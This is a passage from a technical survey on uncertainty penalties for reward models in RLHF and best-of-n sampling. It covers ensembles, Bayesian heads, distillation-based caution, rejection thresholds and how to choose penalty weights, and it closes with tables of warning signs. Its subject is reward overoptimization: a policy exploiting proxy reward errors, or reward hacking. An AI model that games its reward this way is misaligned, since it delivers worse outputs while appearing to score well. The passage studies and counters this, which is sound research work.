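| Penalized reward μ − σ | 1.94 | 1.70 | 2.26 | 0.23 |
| Advantage | −0.13 | −1.16 | 1.28 | |

Without the penalty, GRPO raises the probability of B and hardly changes that of C. With it, GRPO raises C and lowers B.

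Any part of the penalty that all responses in a group share has no effect. If the prompt is unfamiliar and every response becomes 1 point more uncertain, all three penalized rewards fall by 1 and the advantages stay the same. Centring the penalty as in UP-RLHF also has no effect here. A developer who wants smaller updates on unfamiliar prompts has to reduce the advantages directly. The reliability weights of Pan and colleagues could do this if no later step rescales them.

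Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger of group normalization with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a wordy one full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. They blame standardization for amplifying the unreliable score, but its two steps have different effects. Subtracting the mean makes the useful answer's advantage negative. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the ratio between the two advantages at 11 to 1 and limits the effect of an extreme score, because no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3, or about 1.73. A per-response penalty acts on the unreliable score itself. Lowering the wordy answer's score by more than 12 points would put it below the useful one.

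Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies errors when the responses in a group have nearly equal rewards. Suppose three responses all have a mean reward of 2.0, with ensemble standard deviations of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10. These differences are well within the error of a five-member ensemble. After the penalty, the advantages are 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39, as large as in a group with real differences in quality. Adding 0.1 to the divisor reduces them to 0.16, 0.08 and −0.25.

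### What to log during a run

The penalized reward alone cannot show whether a penalty is working, because it combines the reward, the uncertainty and any rescaling. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average uncertainty of each batch and measured the reward on validation prompts every 100 steps. A fuller log would contain:

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Mean reward μ and penalty kσ, separately | μ rises while the penalty stays flat and independent evaluations fall: the estimate is missing the errors |
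| Average uncertainty and its highest 1% in each batch | A steady rise: the penalty is too weak, or the scaling has reduced it |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Almost no movement: the policy may be safe only because it has barely changed |
| Response length, and its correlation with the penalty | Responses shorten under a summed token penalty or lengthen under an averaged one |
| Every scaling factor, including σ̄ | A trend, which changes the effective β or learning rate during the run |
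| Standard deviation within each GRPO group, before and after the penalty | Values near zero: the advantages consist mostly of noise |
| Share of prompts on which the penalty changes the top response | Near zero: the penalty has little influence on what the policy learns |
| Gold reward or human judgement on held-out prompts | A decline while the penalized reward rises: overoptimization despite the penalty |

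Storing each ensemble member's score for a sample of responses takes little space and lets a developer recompute the penalty under another rule or weight without repeating the run. The recomputed values apply only to the responses the policy generated in that run, and training with a different penalty would have produced different responses.

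## Penalizing and rejecting candidates in best-of-n sampling

Penalties take the least compute to test in best-of-n sampling, because the reference model generates the candidates without regard to reward and the penalty only affects which one the system returns. A developer can therefore generate and score a pool of responses once, then try every rule and weight on it.

### Re-ranking a stored pool

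A test of best-of-16 that draws 16 responses and looks only at the winner wastes the other 15. Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues instead draw a large pool for each prompt and average over every group of n responses within it:

1. Draw N responses to each prompt, and store the estimated reward, the uncertainty and the gold reward of each.
2. Choose a penalty, compute the penalized rewards and sort the pool from lowest to highest.
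3. Work out how often each response would win. The response at position i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below it. Its share of wins is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. Average the gold rewards, using these shares as weights.

In a pool of five with groups of three, the top response wins 60% of the groups, the second 30% and the third 10%. Trying another weight requires repeating only steps 2 to 4, with one sort per prompt. Both papers use 1,000 prompts with 12,500 responses per prompt, and storing five ensemble scores for each response takes about 250 megabytes. The estimate is least precise at the largest n. When n equals the pool size, there is only one group, so each prompt contributes a single response.

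A penalty that fails this test will probably fail in PPO too, but passing is weaker evidence that it will work there. PPO can find responses so rare under the reference model that no pool of practical size would contain them, and the uncertainty estimate must also work on those responses.

### Ranking or rejecting

An uncertainty estimate can lower a candidate's rank or remove the candidate altogether. Suppose five candidates have these rewards and standard deviations:

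| Candidate | μ | σ | μ − σ | μ − 2σ | σ at most 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | yes |
| E | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | yes |
| F | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | yes |
| G | 4.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | no |
| H | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | no |

Plain best-of-n returns H. Ranking by the lower bound returns G at both k = 1 and k = 2. Discarding every candidate with σ above 1.0 and ranking the rest by μ returns F. The threshold removes G because its σ is 0.1 over the limit, although G has the highest lower bound by a wide margin. Below the limit, σ has no effect on the ranking, so F beats E despite having a larger σ. A developer can combine the rules by discarding first and then ranking the remaining candidates by μ − kσ, which returns F at k = 1 and E at k = 2.

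Ranking lets a high enough reward make up for any amount of uncertainty, which becomes a weakness as n grows. In the earlier example of familiar and odd responses, a deduction of two standard deviations let a familiar response win nearly every time with 1,000 candidates. With 100,000, the largest overestimate among the odd responses is nearly four standard deviations, and an odd response wins slightly more than half the time. A threshold of 1.5 would exclude the odd responses at any n if the estimated spreads were right, but estimates from a five-member ensemble are often wrong. About 2% of the odd responses, whose true spread is 3, would get an estimate below 1.0. They would pass even a stricter threshold and receive no deduction.

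| Procedure | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by μ − kσ | The spread is in reward points and tracks actual errors; n is moderate | A large n finds errors bigger than the deduction |
| Reject above a threshold, then rank by μ | The uncertainty puts responses in a sensible order but has no natural scale, or one bad answer is very costly | Good but unusual responses are lost |
| Return a default when too few candidates survive | Some prompts are unfamiliar and an acceptable default exists | The default replaces answers that were good enough |
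| Limit n or soften the selection | There is no uncertainty estimate | Reliable and unreliable high scores get the same treatment |

The developer can set the threshold using responses that people have checked and found acceptable, written by the same model for the same kinds of prompt. These must stay out of the reward model's training data, where its uncertainty would be unusually low. For m responses and a tolerated rejection rate α, the threshold is the uncertainty at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the values are sorted from smallest to largest. With 200 responses and a rate of 5%, this is the 191st value. A new acceptable response from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order, so its uncertainty exceeds the threshold with probability at most 10/201, just under 5%. The threshold in the example corresponds to a 191st value of 1.0.

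This guarantee limits how many acceptable responses the filter rejects, but not how many overrated ones it lets through. A developer can measure the latter by taking the winners at large n from the stored pool and counting how many of those with a poor gold reward the threshold would have removed. The 5% is also an average, and the filter may reject unusual responses, which may include the best ones, far more often than ordinary acceptable responses.

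On an unfamiliar prompt, every candidate may fail. The default could then be a random response from the reference model, a refusal, or a referral to a person. If a share p of a prompt's candidates would pass, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, that is 44% with 16 candidates and 4% with 64. Drawing more candidates until one passes makes the check less reliable, because on an unfamiliar prompt the few that pass are mostly those whose uncertainty is underestimated. It is safer to return the default whenever fewer than, say, a tenth of the candidates pass.

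The developer can also use the stored pool to test a simple threshold by ranking rejected responses last and giving each the gold reward of the default. A rejected response is then selected only when every candidate in its group has been rejected. The experiments below all test ranking or softened selection, so the case for hard thresholds rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

### Results for ensembles and Bayesian reward models

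Coste and colleagues' main best-of-n test used the proxies with 44 million parameters. With clean labels, the ensembles' gold reward at n = 12,500 was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When a quarter of the labels were reversed, it was up to about 75% higher. The plain ensemble mean also improved gold reward, but it overoptimized with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty didn't overoptimize with either clean or noisy labels.

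Both percentages compare results at the end of the curve. With noisy labels, single models tended to overoptimize, so stopping each one at its best n would have narrowed the gap. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n, so the 30% probably comes more from better ranking than from preventing overoptimization. Validation loss would not have identified the safest single model in advance. Among the proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

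They also compared the selected responses prompt by prompt. The table shows how often each ensemble rule beat single reward models at n = 12,500 with noisy labels. Two equally good rules would each win 50% of comparisons.

| Size of each proxy | Ensemble mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |

With the 44M proxies, the minimum had a win rate of 58.3%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from averaging five models, and the penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 points. At 44M, this gain is smaller than the variation between the five single models used as opponents. Win rates understate the benefit of a penalty that prevents a few very bad choices, because they don't measure the size of each difference.

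One of the sample prompts asks for the airport closest to Seattle. The answers selected by the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all name the right airport, but they give its distance as 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles respectively, which cannot all be correct. If the small models in an ensemble cannot check a distance, a wrong figure gives their scores no cause to diverge, so neither the minimum nor the variance penalty removes this kind of error.

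Yang and colleagues ran nearly the same test with their Bayesian reward model, built on a 70-million-parameter Pythia network. With the ordinary single model, the gold reward fell at large n. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty improved the gold reward considerably, and the penalized proxy reward dropped furthest below the unpenalized one at large n, where the selected responses are least typical. Standard-deviation and variance penalties performed about equally, though variance was perhaps slightly better, mainly at small n. One likely reason is that the reward estimates for responses selected at small n have modest spreads, for which the variance penalty is milder and interferes less with a ranking that is still sound. An unpenalized ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and adding the Bayesian penalty improved it further. Yang and colleagues report these results as curves without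 error bars, so the small differences are weak evidence.

### Caution: a student network's prediction error

Ensembles multiply the cost of scoring. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need only one reward model and a small extra network. They reverse random network distillation, a method for exploration in which an agent earns a bonus wherever a student network fails to predict the output of a fixed target network. Such failures indicate unfamiliar territory, which an explorer should visit and a cautious selector should avoid. The method has four steps:

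1. Take the internal activations of the frozen reward model, after its first ten layers, as the target.
2. Have the policy answer a set of training prompts, and train the student to predict the activations for those answers. This requires prompts but no labels.
3. For each new candidate, use the student's squared prediction error as the uncertainty.
4. Rescale rewards and errors to mean 0 and variance 1 on a separate set of responses, then rank candidates by the reward minus a multiple of the error.

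The rescaling in step 4 is necessary because a prediction error is not in reward points.

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. A selected answer counted as right only if its final result was correct. The student trained on at most 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from outside that domain. Each table cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

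| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points and nearly removes the decline. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues highlight is relative and compares the new method's peak with the old method's endpoint. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward works better than combining it with the penalty. The reward model is so unreliable there that anything that reduces its influence helps, so these results are weak evidence for combining the two.

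Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts ask for the final number in a set format. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most answers contain the right result, but some do not follow the format, and the penalty filters those out. Their examples of overrated answers are wordy and lack the required ending. Their baselines do not include a rule that discards badly formatted answers before ranking. Such a baseline would show how much of the gain depends on the student network.

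With the same heavy penalty weight, a student that predicts the reward model's activations reached 81.0% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 74.9% for one that predicts a random network's output. Students with the reward model's own architecture had about half the prediction error of simplified ones but led to lower accuracy, at 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. When a student can predict the activations for almost any text, its error no longer distinguishes typical answers from odd ones.

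Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified setting. Each response is a vector of features drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is linear and depends only on features in a subspace V. The learned reward agrees with it there but also gives weight to irrelevant features outside V. Ordinary best-of-n then achieves, on average, a fixed share of the true reward of the best candidate:

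1/√(1 + ρ), where ρ = (variance of the irrelevant part of the reward)/(variance of the true reward).

If the variances are equal, the selected response's share of the best candidate's reward is 71% at every n. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the length of a response's component outside V can raise this share. If the penalty's weight is at least as large as the learned reward's weight on the irrelevant features, the penalized reward never exceeds the true one. The selected response then falls short of the best candidate by at most a constant on average, and this constant does not depend on n. Since the best candidate's reward grows like √(2 log n), the share approaches 100% as n increases. The last step of the proof is to show that the student's prediction error approximates the length of the component outside V.

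In this setting, the true reward also keeps rising under ordinary best-of-n, because the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the model by Gao and colleagues in which optimization never does harm. The theorem is therefore about capturing more of the available gain, not about preventing the decline seen on GSM8K. Its proof relies on an unstated assumption that relevant and irrelevant features are uncorrelated across responses. The argument fails if, for instance, length is irrelevant but good answers tend to be long.

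The training data are a larger gap between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem assumes the student is trained only on responses that lie entirely within V, but the experiments train it on the policy's own answers, which come from the same source as the candidates. In the linear version of the theory, such data would cover every direction, so the student would match its target everywhere and the penalty would vanish. In practice, the method must depend on the student learning common patterns better than rare ones, which fits the finding that an overly accurate student does worse. The theorem also uses a random target network, the variant that performed poorly in the experiments.

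### Limiting n or softening the selection

A developer without an uncertainty estimate can still select less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as hedging on the proxy reward. It shows that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-n, the familiar rise and then decline in true reward as selection gets stronger is inevitable. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the selection strength at which true reward peaks.

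For best-of-n, we can locate that peak by differentiating average true quality with respect to n. Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and g(u) the average true quality at that rank. The winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), so the average true quality is the integral of g(u)·n·u^(n−1). Its derivative with respect to n is the average of g(u)·(log u + 1/n) under the same density. Since log u averages −1/n, this is the covariance between g(u) and log u. Increasing n therefore raises average true quality as long as higher-ranked responses still tend to be better among likely winners, and the peak comes where the covariance reaches zero.

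Suppose g(u) = u − 0.5u⁹⁹. True quality then rises up to about the 96th percentile and drops to 0.5 at the top. Average quality is 0.50 for a single response, peaks at 0.87 with n = 15, and falls back to 0.54 at n = 1,000. Finding this peak requires knowing the true quality of a sample of responses, which a stored pool with gold rewards or human ratings can provide. This method still sets one n for all prompts, although the reward model may be reliable on some and not on others.

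Soft best-of-n selects randomly among the n candidates, with probability proportional to exp(μ/T), where T is a temperature. In the earlier example, at T = 1, it would return H half the time and G a third of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and returns the best of them. This method closely approximates the policy with the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence. Yu and colleagues doubt that it can add much, since the KL divergence of ordinary best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

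Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how much selection an imperfect reward model can support. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward over the reference model's responses. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times more likely, so the average squared error over the responses it returns is at most nε², and the average error at most √n · ε. A small n, however, may contain no good response. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall from a better policy π\* is at most

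R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/n + √n · ε.

R_max is the largest possible reward. C measures coverage as the average of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses sampled from π\*, so it is large when the reference model rarely writes what the better policy would write. Even with the best n, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n can do no better. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than (1/4) · √C · ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring the other factors, ε^(2/3) is 0.01 and ε is 0.001.

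Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower limit up to a constant factor. It has a strength s, separate from n:

1. Draw n responses and find the level c at which max(0, reward − c)/s averages 1 over them.
2. Draw n fresh responses and consider them one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, reward − c)/(R_max − c), and return the first one accepted.
3. If none passes, return one more fresh response from the reference model.

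This approximates the policy that maximizes average reward minus s times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, which penalizes making a rare response much more likely far more heavily than KL divergence does. The shortfall is at most a constant times (√C · ε + s·C + ε²/s), and setting s = ε/√C makes the three terms equal. Once n is large enough, the bound no longer depends on it, so more sampling cannot push the result below the guaranteed level, though accuracy may still fall if it starts above that level. The ideal s depends on C and ε, which are unknown, so a developer has to tune s.

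The algorithm's protection comes from limiting how much any one response can gain in probability. Despite its name, it uses no uncertainty estimate for individual responses. If the five candidates represented the reference model's full range, with R_max = 5 and s = 1, the level c would be about 2.6, and the method would return H 47.5% of the time, G 39.5%, F 11.5% and E 1.5%. H would still be the most likely choice, although its reward is the least certain.

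On GSM8K, with the OpenAssistant reward model and several reference models, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while their algorithm's accuracy kept rising or held steady and in some tests peaked higher. According to Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Adam Block) with the first, the algorithm struggles to beat best-of-n at a well-chosen n in most settings because it holds back all unusual responses alike. When they combined their own penalty with chi-squared, softened or Poisson selection on GSM8K, the results were about as stable as with the penalty alone, which suggests that softening adds little once the ranking accounts for atypical responses.

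## Choosing the penalty weight

The optimizer can exploit the reward model's errors if the penalty weight is zero, and it ignores the reward if the weight is infinite. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes both extremes for a planner that learns from logged data. Without a penalty, the planner chooses the plans that do best in the learned model, and these are likely to do worse in reality. With an infinite penalty, it optimizes only for staying near the data. Developers look for a useful weight between these extremes by fixing a confidence level, searching, using a formula, or limiting the average uncertainty and letting the weight adjust to meet that limit.

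### Starting from a confidence level

In AdvPO, the radius b defines a region that contains the true reward weights with probability 1 − δ. Zhang and colleagues find it hard to fix δ in advance. When δ is small, the region is large and probably contains the true weights, but it can make PPO too pessimistic to find a good policy. Increasing δ shrinks the region, which may then miss the true weights and steer PPO in the wrong direction.

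A rough calculation shows that statistics alone leaves b uncertain by a factor of 40. The calculation assumes that the errors in the reward weights are normal and that M is their inverse covariance matrix. For a single response chosen in advance, the estimate minus 1.64 standard deviations is a 95% lower bound, so b = 1.64 is enough. A region that contains all 4,096 reward weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model at once with 95% probability needs b² of about 4,250, or b of about 65. The policy falls between these cases because it chooses responses after the reward model has made its errors but cannot exploit every direction at once.

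*RewardUQ* also sets the width of its intervals by hand, with k = 2 for an ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but k = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The methods measure spread differently, so the difference in k doesn't reflect a difference in caution. The exact formula for the Bayesian head multiplies each training pair's contribution to H by at most 1/4, and *RewardUQ* leaves this factor out to save computation. If the data dominate H, leaving it out at least halves the spread, so k = 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the theoretical standard deviation or less. A developer who copies k from another project therefore needs to use the same definition of spread.

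Calibration tests narrow the choice of k only a little. *RewardUQ* compares predicted preference probabilities with how often the preference occurs. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap was below 0.1 for all four methods. The error of the interval limits was below 0.01, but this measure counts only limits on the wrong side of the observed frequency. Very wide intervals therefore have a low error, so a low error cannot show that k is small enough. Across all datasets and model sizes, the limits' error typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Larger models were generally more overconfident.

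These measurements come from RewardBench, a fixed set of response pairs, and *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. An optimizer selects responses whose rewards are too high, so a k that gives valid bounds on ordinary responses will probably be too small for selected ones. A developer with a gold reward on the same scale as the proxy can measure the k that selected responses need. For each best-of-256 winner, the developer divides the proxy's overestimate by the response's σ. The 90th percentile of these ratios is the k at which the lower bound holds for 90% of the winners. Ranking with that k changes the winners, so the developer has to repeat the measurement until k stabilizes.

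### Searching, and the trouble with validation reward

Zhang and colleagues tune B = b² by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15. The deduction is proportional to b, which only goes from 1 to 3.9, so the search is narrower than it looks. They keep the B that stabilizes the average uncertainty late in training and whose best checkpoint has the highest average reward on validation prompts.

They do not name the model that supplies this validation reward. In the runs on human preferences, the only reward model they describe is the one that PPO optimizes, so this proxy almost certainly supplies the validation reward too. Using new prompts doesn't make the validation reward independent of the training reward, because if the proxy overrates long answers, it will overrate them on validation prompts as well.

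Selecting B by validation reward alone would therefore lead to the smallest value, since a weaker penalty lets the policy reach a higher proxy reward. Validation reward can still rule out a B so large that the policy hardly improves, but only the requirement that uncertainty stabilize rules out a B that is too small. Together, the criteria select roughly the weakest penalty that keeps uncertainty from rising. This rule is reasonable but relies completely on the uncertainty estimate, because errors that the estimate misses raise the validation reward without raising the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also do not define "stable" numerically, so two developers could choose different values from the same curves.

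Coste and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing weights using the gold model's scores, which a practitioner would not have. They report λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best, and for each PPO method they show the KL weight with the best final performance. Because they use the same scores to select and report results, the results also look slightly better than those of a new run would.

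Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) notes that the field has no natural validation criterion and calls the choice of hyperparameters an open question. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found large gains over MOPO on simulated control tasks by tuning the uncertainty penalty jointly with other key settings. Simple uncertainty measures were enough once the settings were right. A simulator can supply a policy's true return, but a language model developer has to get the equivalent from people or an independent judge.

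### The formula λ = 1/(2β) and the hundredfold gap

The entropic rule gives a penalty weight without tuning. If the reward is normally distributed and the adversary has the same KL penalty β per nat as the policy, the variance weight is λ = 1/(2β). At β = 0.01, the KL weight that Coste and colleagues use in PPO, λ is 50. They set λ to 0.5 in their main comparisons and to 0.1 when they measure how the ensemble's variance changes during training.

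For a response with σ = 1, λ = 0.5 deducts half a point and λ = 50 deducts 50 points. Hahami and colleagues support their formula with a derivation but no training runs, so the published evidence favors the smaller value.

Rescaling the rewards changes λ and β in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. The formula sets λβ to 0.5, whereas Coste and colleagues' settings give 0.005. Reward units therefore explain this gap only if the code rescales the reward between subtracting the uncertainty penalty and applying the KL penalty, and it would have to divide by 100 to explain the whole gap. Units do matter when a developer reuses λ = 0.5 with another reward model.

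Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variance. To explain the whole discrepancy in λ, disagreement would have to overstate the variance of the errors a hundredfold, or their standard deviation tenfold. Disagreement among ensemble members that share a pretrained network is more likely to understate the variance, which would call for a λ above the formula's value. However, Coste and colleagues train with the ordinary comparison loss and do not fix each member's zero point, so part of the disagreement may be arbitrary.

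With five ensemble members, a variance estimate is noisy even if it is right on average. In the earlier example, response C has a variance of 0.056. At λ = 50, the penalty deducts 2.8 points from C's score, with a typical error of about 2 points, which is much larger than C's 0.5-point lead over A. At λ = 0.5, the error is 0.02 points. A smaller weight can therefore work better simply because it adds less noise to the ranking.

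**Non-Gaussian ensembles.** With five members, a deduction of more than 2σ puts the cautious reward below the lowest score. The exact entropic rule never does this, but the variance penalty does whenever σ is above 2/λ, which is 4 points for λ = 0.5 and 0.04 points for λ = 50. At β = 0.01, the entropic rule's deductions for responses A, C and B equal those of a variance penalty with λ = 21, 5.1 and 1.7. The more the members disagree, the further the appropriate λ falls below 50.

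The derivation uses the same KL weight, β, for the adversary and the policy, but the two need not be equal. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's weight could be cβ instead, which gives λ = 1/(2cβ). With c = 100, the formula agrees with Coste and colleagues. But c then replaces λ as the free weight, and the derivation doesn't determine its value.

The formula also assumes that the policy reaches the optimum for its β, but short PPO runs stop far from it. If the reference model's responses have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). For s = 1 and β = 0.01, that is 5,000 nats, whereas most of the runs by Coste and colleagues stay below 150. A divergence of 150 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.058, which gives a λ of 8.7. Best-of-n has no β, but the same calculation can be applied to its KL divergence. With 12,500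 samples, the divergence is about 8.4 nats, which gives a λ of 2.1.

| Basis for the variance weight | λ |
|---|---|
| Formula at β = 0.01 | 50 |
| Exact entropic rule at β = 0.01, for A, C and B | 21, 5.1 and 1.7 |
| Formula, with β matched to a divergence of 150 nats (s = 1) | 8.7 |
| Formula, with β matched to best of 12,500 (s = 1) | 2.1 |
| Coste and colleagues, main comparisons | 0.5 |
| Coste and colleagues, variance measurements | 0.1 |

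The shape of the ensemble's scores and the short training runs can account for much of the gap, and noise in the variance is another reason to choose a lower weight. The rest of the gap may come from calibration or from the shared β, but these experiments cannot separate the two. A developer can reasonably treat 1/(2β) as an upper limit for the search. The value is more plausible as the weight itself for a Bayesian head, whose reward distribution is normal by construction and does not depend on five samples, but even there the two terms that share β need not use the same value.

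### Giving the adversary a budget

The adversary can have a fixed budget instead of a penalty for changing the weights. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) does this for an ensemble of models that predict how an environment responds to actions. The adversary may shift weight towards the models with the worst outcomes, as long as the KL divergence from the original weights stays within κ nats. The adversary's best shift has the same exponential form as in the entropic rule, but the method solves for the temperature that uses up the budget exactly.

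Applied to rewards, this leads to the other common penalty. Lowering the mean of a normal distribution by d costs d²/(2σ²) nats. Setting this equal to κ gives d = σ√(2κ), so the cautious reward is

μ − σ√(2κ).

Penalizing the adversary's reweighting at a fixed rate gives a variance penalty, while limiting it to κ nats gives a standard-deviation penalty with weight k = √(2κ). Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this limit. A weight of k = 1 corresponds to κ = 0.5. For response B, that lets the adversary raise member 5's weight from 20% to about 66%, which lowers the cautious reward to about 1.5, compared with 1.70 from μ − σ. With five members, the largest useful κ is log 5, or about 1.61 nats (k ≈ 1.8), because that is enough to put all the weight on one member. The developer still has to choose κ, but the range from 0 to 1.61 is the same for every five-member ensemble.

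### How much the exact weight matters

Coste and colleagues plot final performance against the penalty weight λ for ensembles of several sizes, with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed. They conclude that "most reasonable values" work well and that the weight may not need tuning. They do not define "reasonable" in the text, where the only weights they give are 0.1 and 0.5.

Measurements during PPO support the claim that a small weight can be enough. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the plain mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, it almost tripled under the plain mean and grew relatively little under the penalty. A weight 500 times smaller than the formula's value at β = 0.01 therefore changed which responses the policy produced.

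The plateau may still be specific to this setup. In best-of-n, averaging five models brought most of the improvement over a single model, so a badly chosen λ could do little harm as long as it was small. The experiments use only one instruction dataset, one gold model, and small policy and proxy models. Coste and colleagues call for replication on other datasets and with larger models. An ensemble of larger reward models may have a different reward scale, and if its members agree more closely on wrong answers, the same λ will deduct too little.

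Other methods have been more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues report that the choice of δ significantly affects AdvPO's performance. In Singha's tests, an agent with a weight below 2 sometimes returned to exploiting a faulty reward. At 5 it avoided the traps, and above 10 it explored less and earned lower returns. Her weight multiplies a different quantity than λ does, so the numbers are not comparable, but roughly doubling a good weight made the agent too cautious.

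### Limiting average uncertainty

A developer may find it easier to say how much uncertainty is acceptable than how many reward points it should cost. The problem then becomes

maximize average μ − β · KL, subject to average σ² ≤ C.

The weight λ becomes the multiplier on the constraint, and training adjusts it. After each batch, the code replaces λ with

max(0, λ + α · (average σ² − C)),

where α is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes such updates as standard in constrained RLHF.

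As of October 2026, no published study appears to control the average uncertainty of a reward ensemble in this way. The nearest precedents limit something else or use a fixed constraint:

| Work | What it constrains | How it sets the weight |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* (2023) | Average harm, as scored by a separate cost model | Adjusts a multiplier during training, using a moving average of the cost |
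| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) | Average harm | Keeps a fixed weight that applies only above the limit |
| Constrained PPO, as Dai and colleagues implement it | Proxy reward, held near the point where gold reward peaks | Adjusts a multiplier, which the original method keeps between −1 and 1 |
| *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) | Departure from the reference policy, weighted by reward variance | Fixes the size of the allowed region |

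Constrained PPO needs a gold model to find the critical proxy reward, so it is more useful as an experimental baseline than as a practical method. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* uses reward variance to let the policy move further from the reference policy on responses with reliable rewards than on those with uncertain ones. According to the paper's analysis, this makes the trained policy less likely to end up worse than the reference.

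Reusing the *Safe RLHF* code for an uncertainty constraint would also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward as λ rises. To keep updates at a steady size, the code divides the combined reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, and it splits the KL term evenly between them. The reward term therefore shrinks while the KL term keeps its size. Raising λ from 0 to 3 makes the KL penalty four times as strong relative to the reward, and a developer could mistake its effect for that of the uncertainty penalty.

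The limit C can be set relative to the starting policy, for example 20% above the average variance of the reference model's responses. But an average can hide a few very uncertain responses. If 99% of responses have a variance of 1, the other 1% can have a variance of 21 before the average reaches 1.2. Logging the highest percentile as well would reveal this.

A stored pool of responses can translate C into a starting value for λ before any training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and finds the multiplier on a safety cost by minimizing a function of one variable. With variance as the cost, that function is

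β · log E_ref[exp((μ − λσ²)/β)] + λC,

with the first term averaged over prompts. At the minimum, either λ is zero or the reweighted responses have an average variance of exactly C.

For example, suppose the five candidates D to H from the best-of-n example are equally likely under the reference model, so their average variance is 1.61. At β = 1 without a penalty, the optimal policy returns H half the time, and the average variance rises to 3.39. A λ of about 0.38 brings it back to 1.61, and the policy then returns H 14% of the time and G 53%. This calculation breaks down at very small β, where nearly all the weight falls on one stored response, so it is better to use a β matched to the divergence the run will actually reach.

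### Signs of a wrong weight

The symptoms below suggest whether to raise or lower the penalty weight. Several can also have other causes, so agreement among symptoms is stronger evidence than any single one.

| Observation | Weight too small | Weight too large |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty during training | Keeps rising | Falls well below the reference model's level |
| Mean reward before the penalty | Climbs while an independent judge's scores fall | Hardly rises, and neither do the judge's scores |
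| Winners in a stored pool | Almost the same as without a penalty | Mostly the responses with the smallest spread, whatever their reward |
| Cautious rewards compared with the members' scores | Close to the mean even where members disagree strongly | Often below the lowest member's score |
| Retraining the ensemble with new seeds | The winners include responses that only one ensemble rates highly | The winners change because noise in the spread decides the ranking |
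| Text of the responses | Long, repetitive or formulaic | Bland and close to the reference model's usual answers |

If the judge's scores fall while uncertainty stays flat, a larger weight will probably not help, and the developer needs a better uncertainty estimate or a stronger KL penalty.

### A tuning procedure
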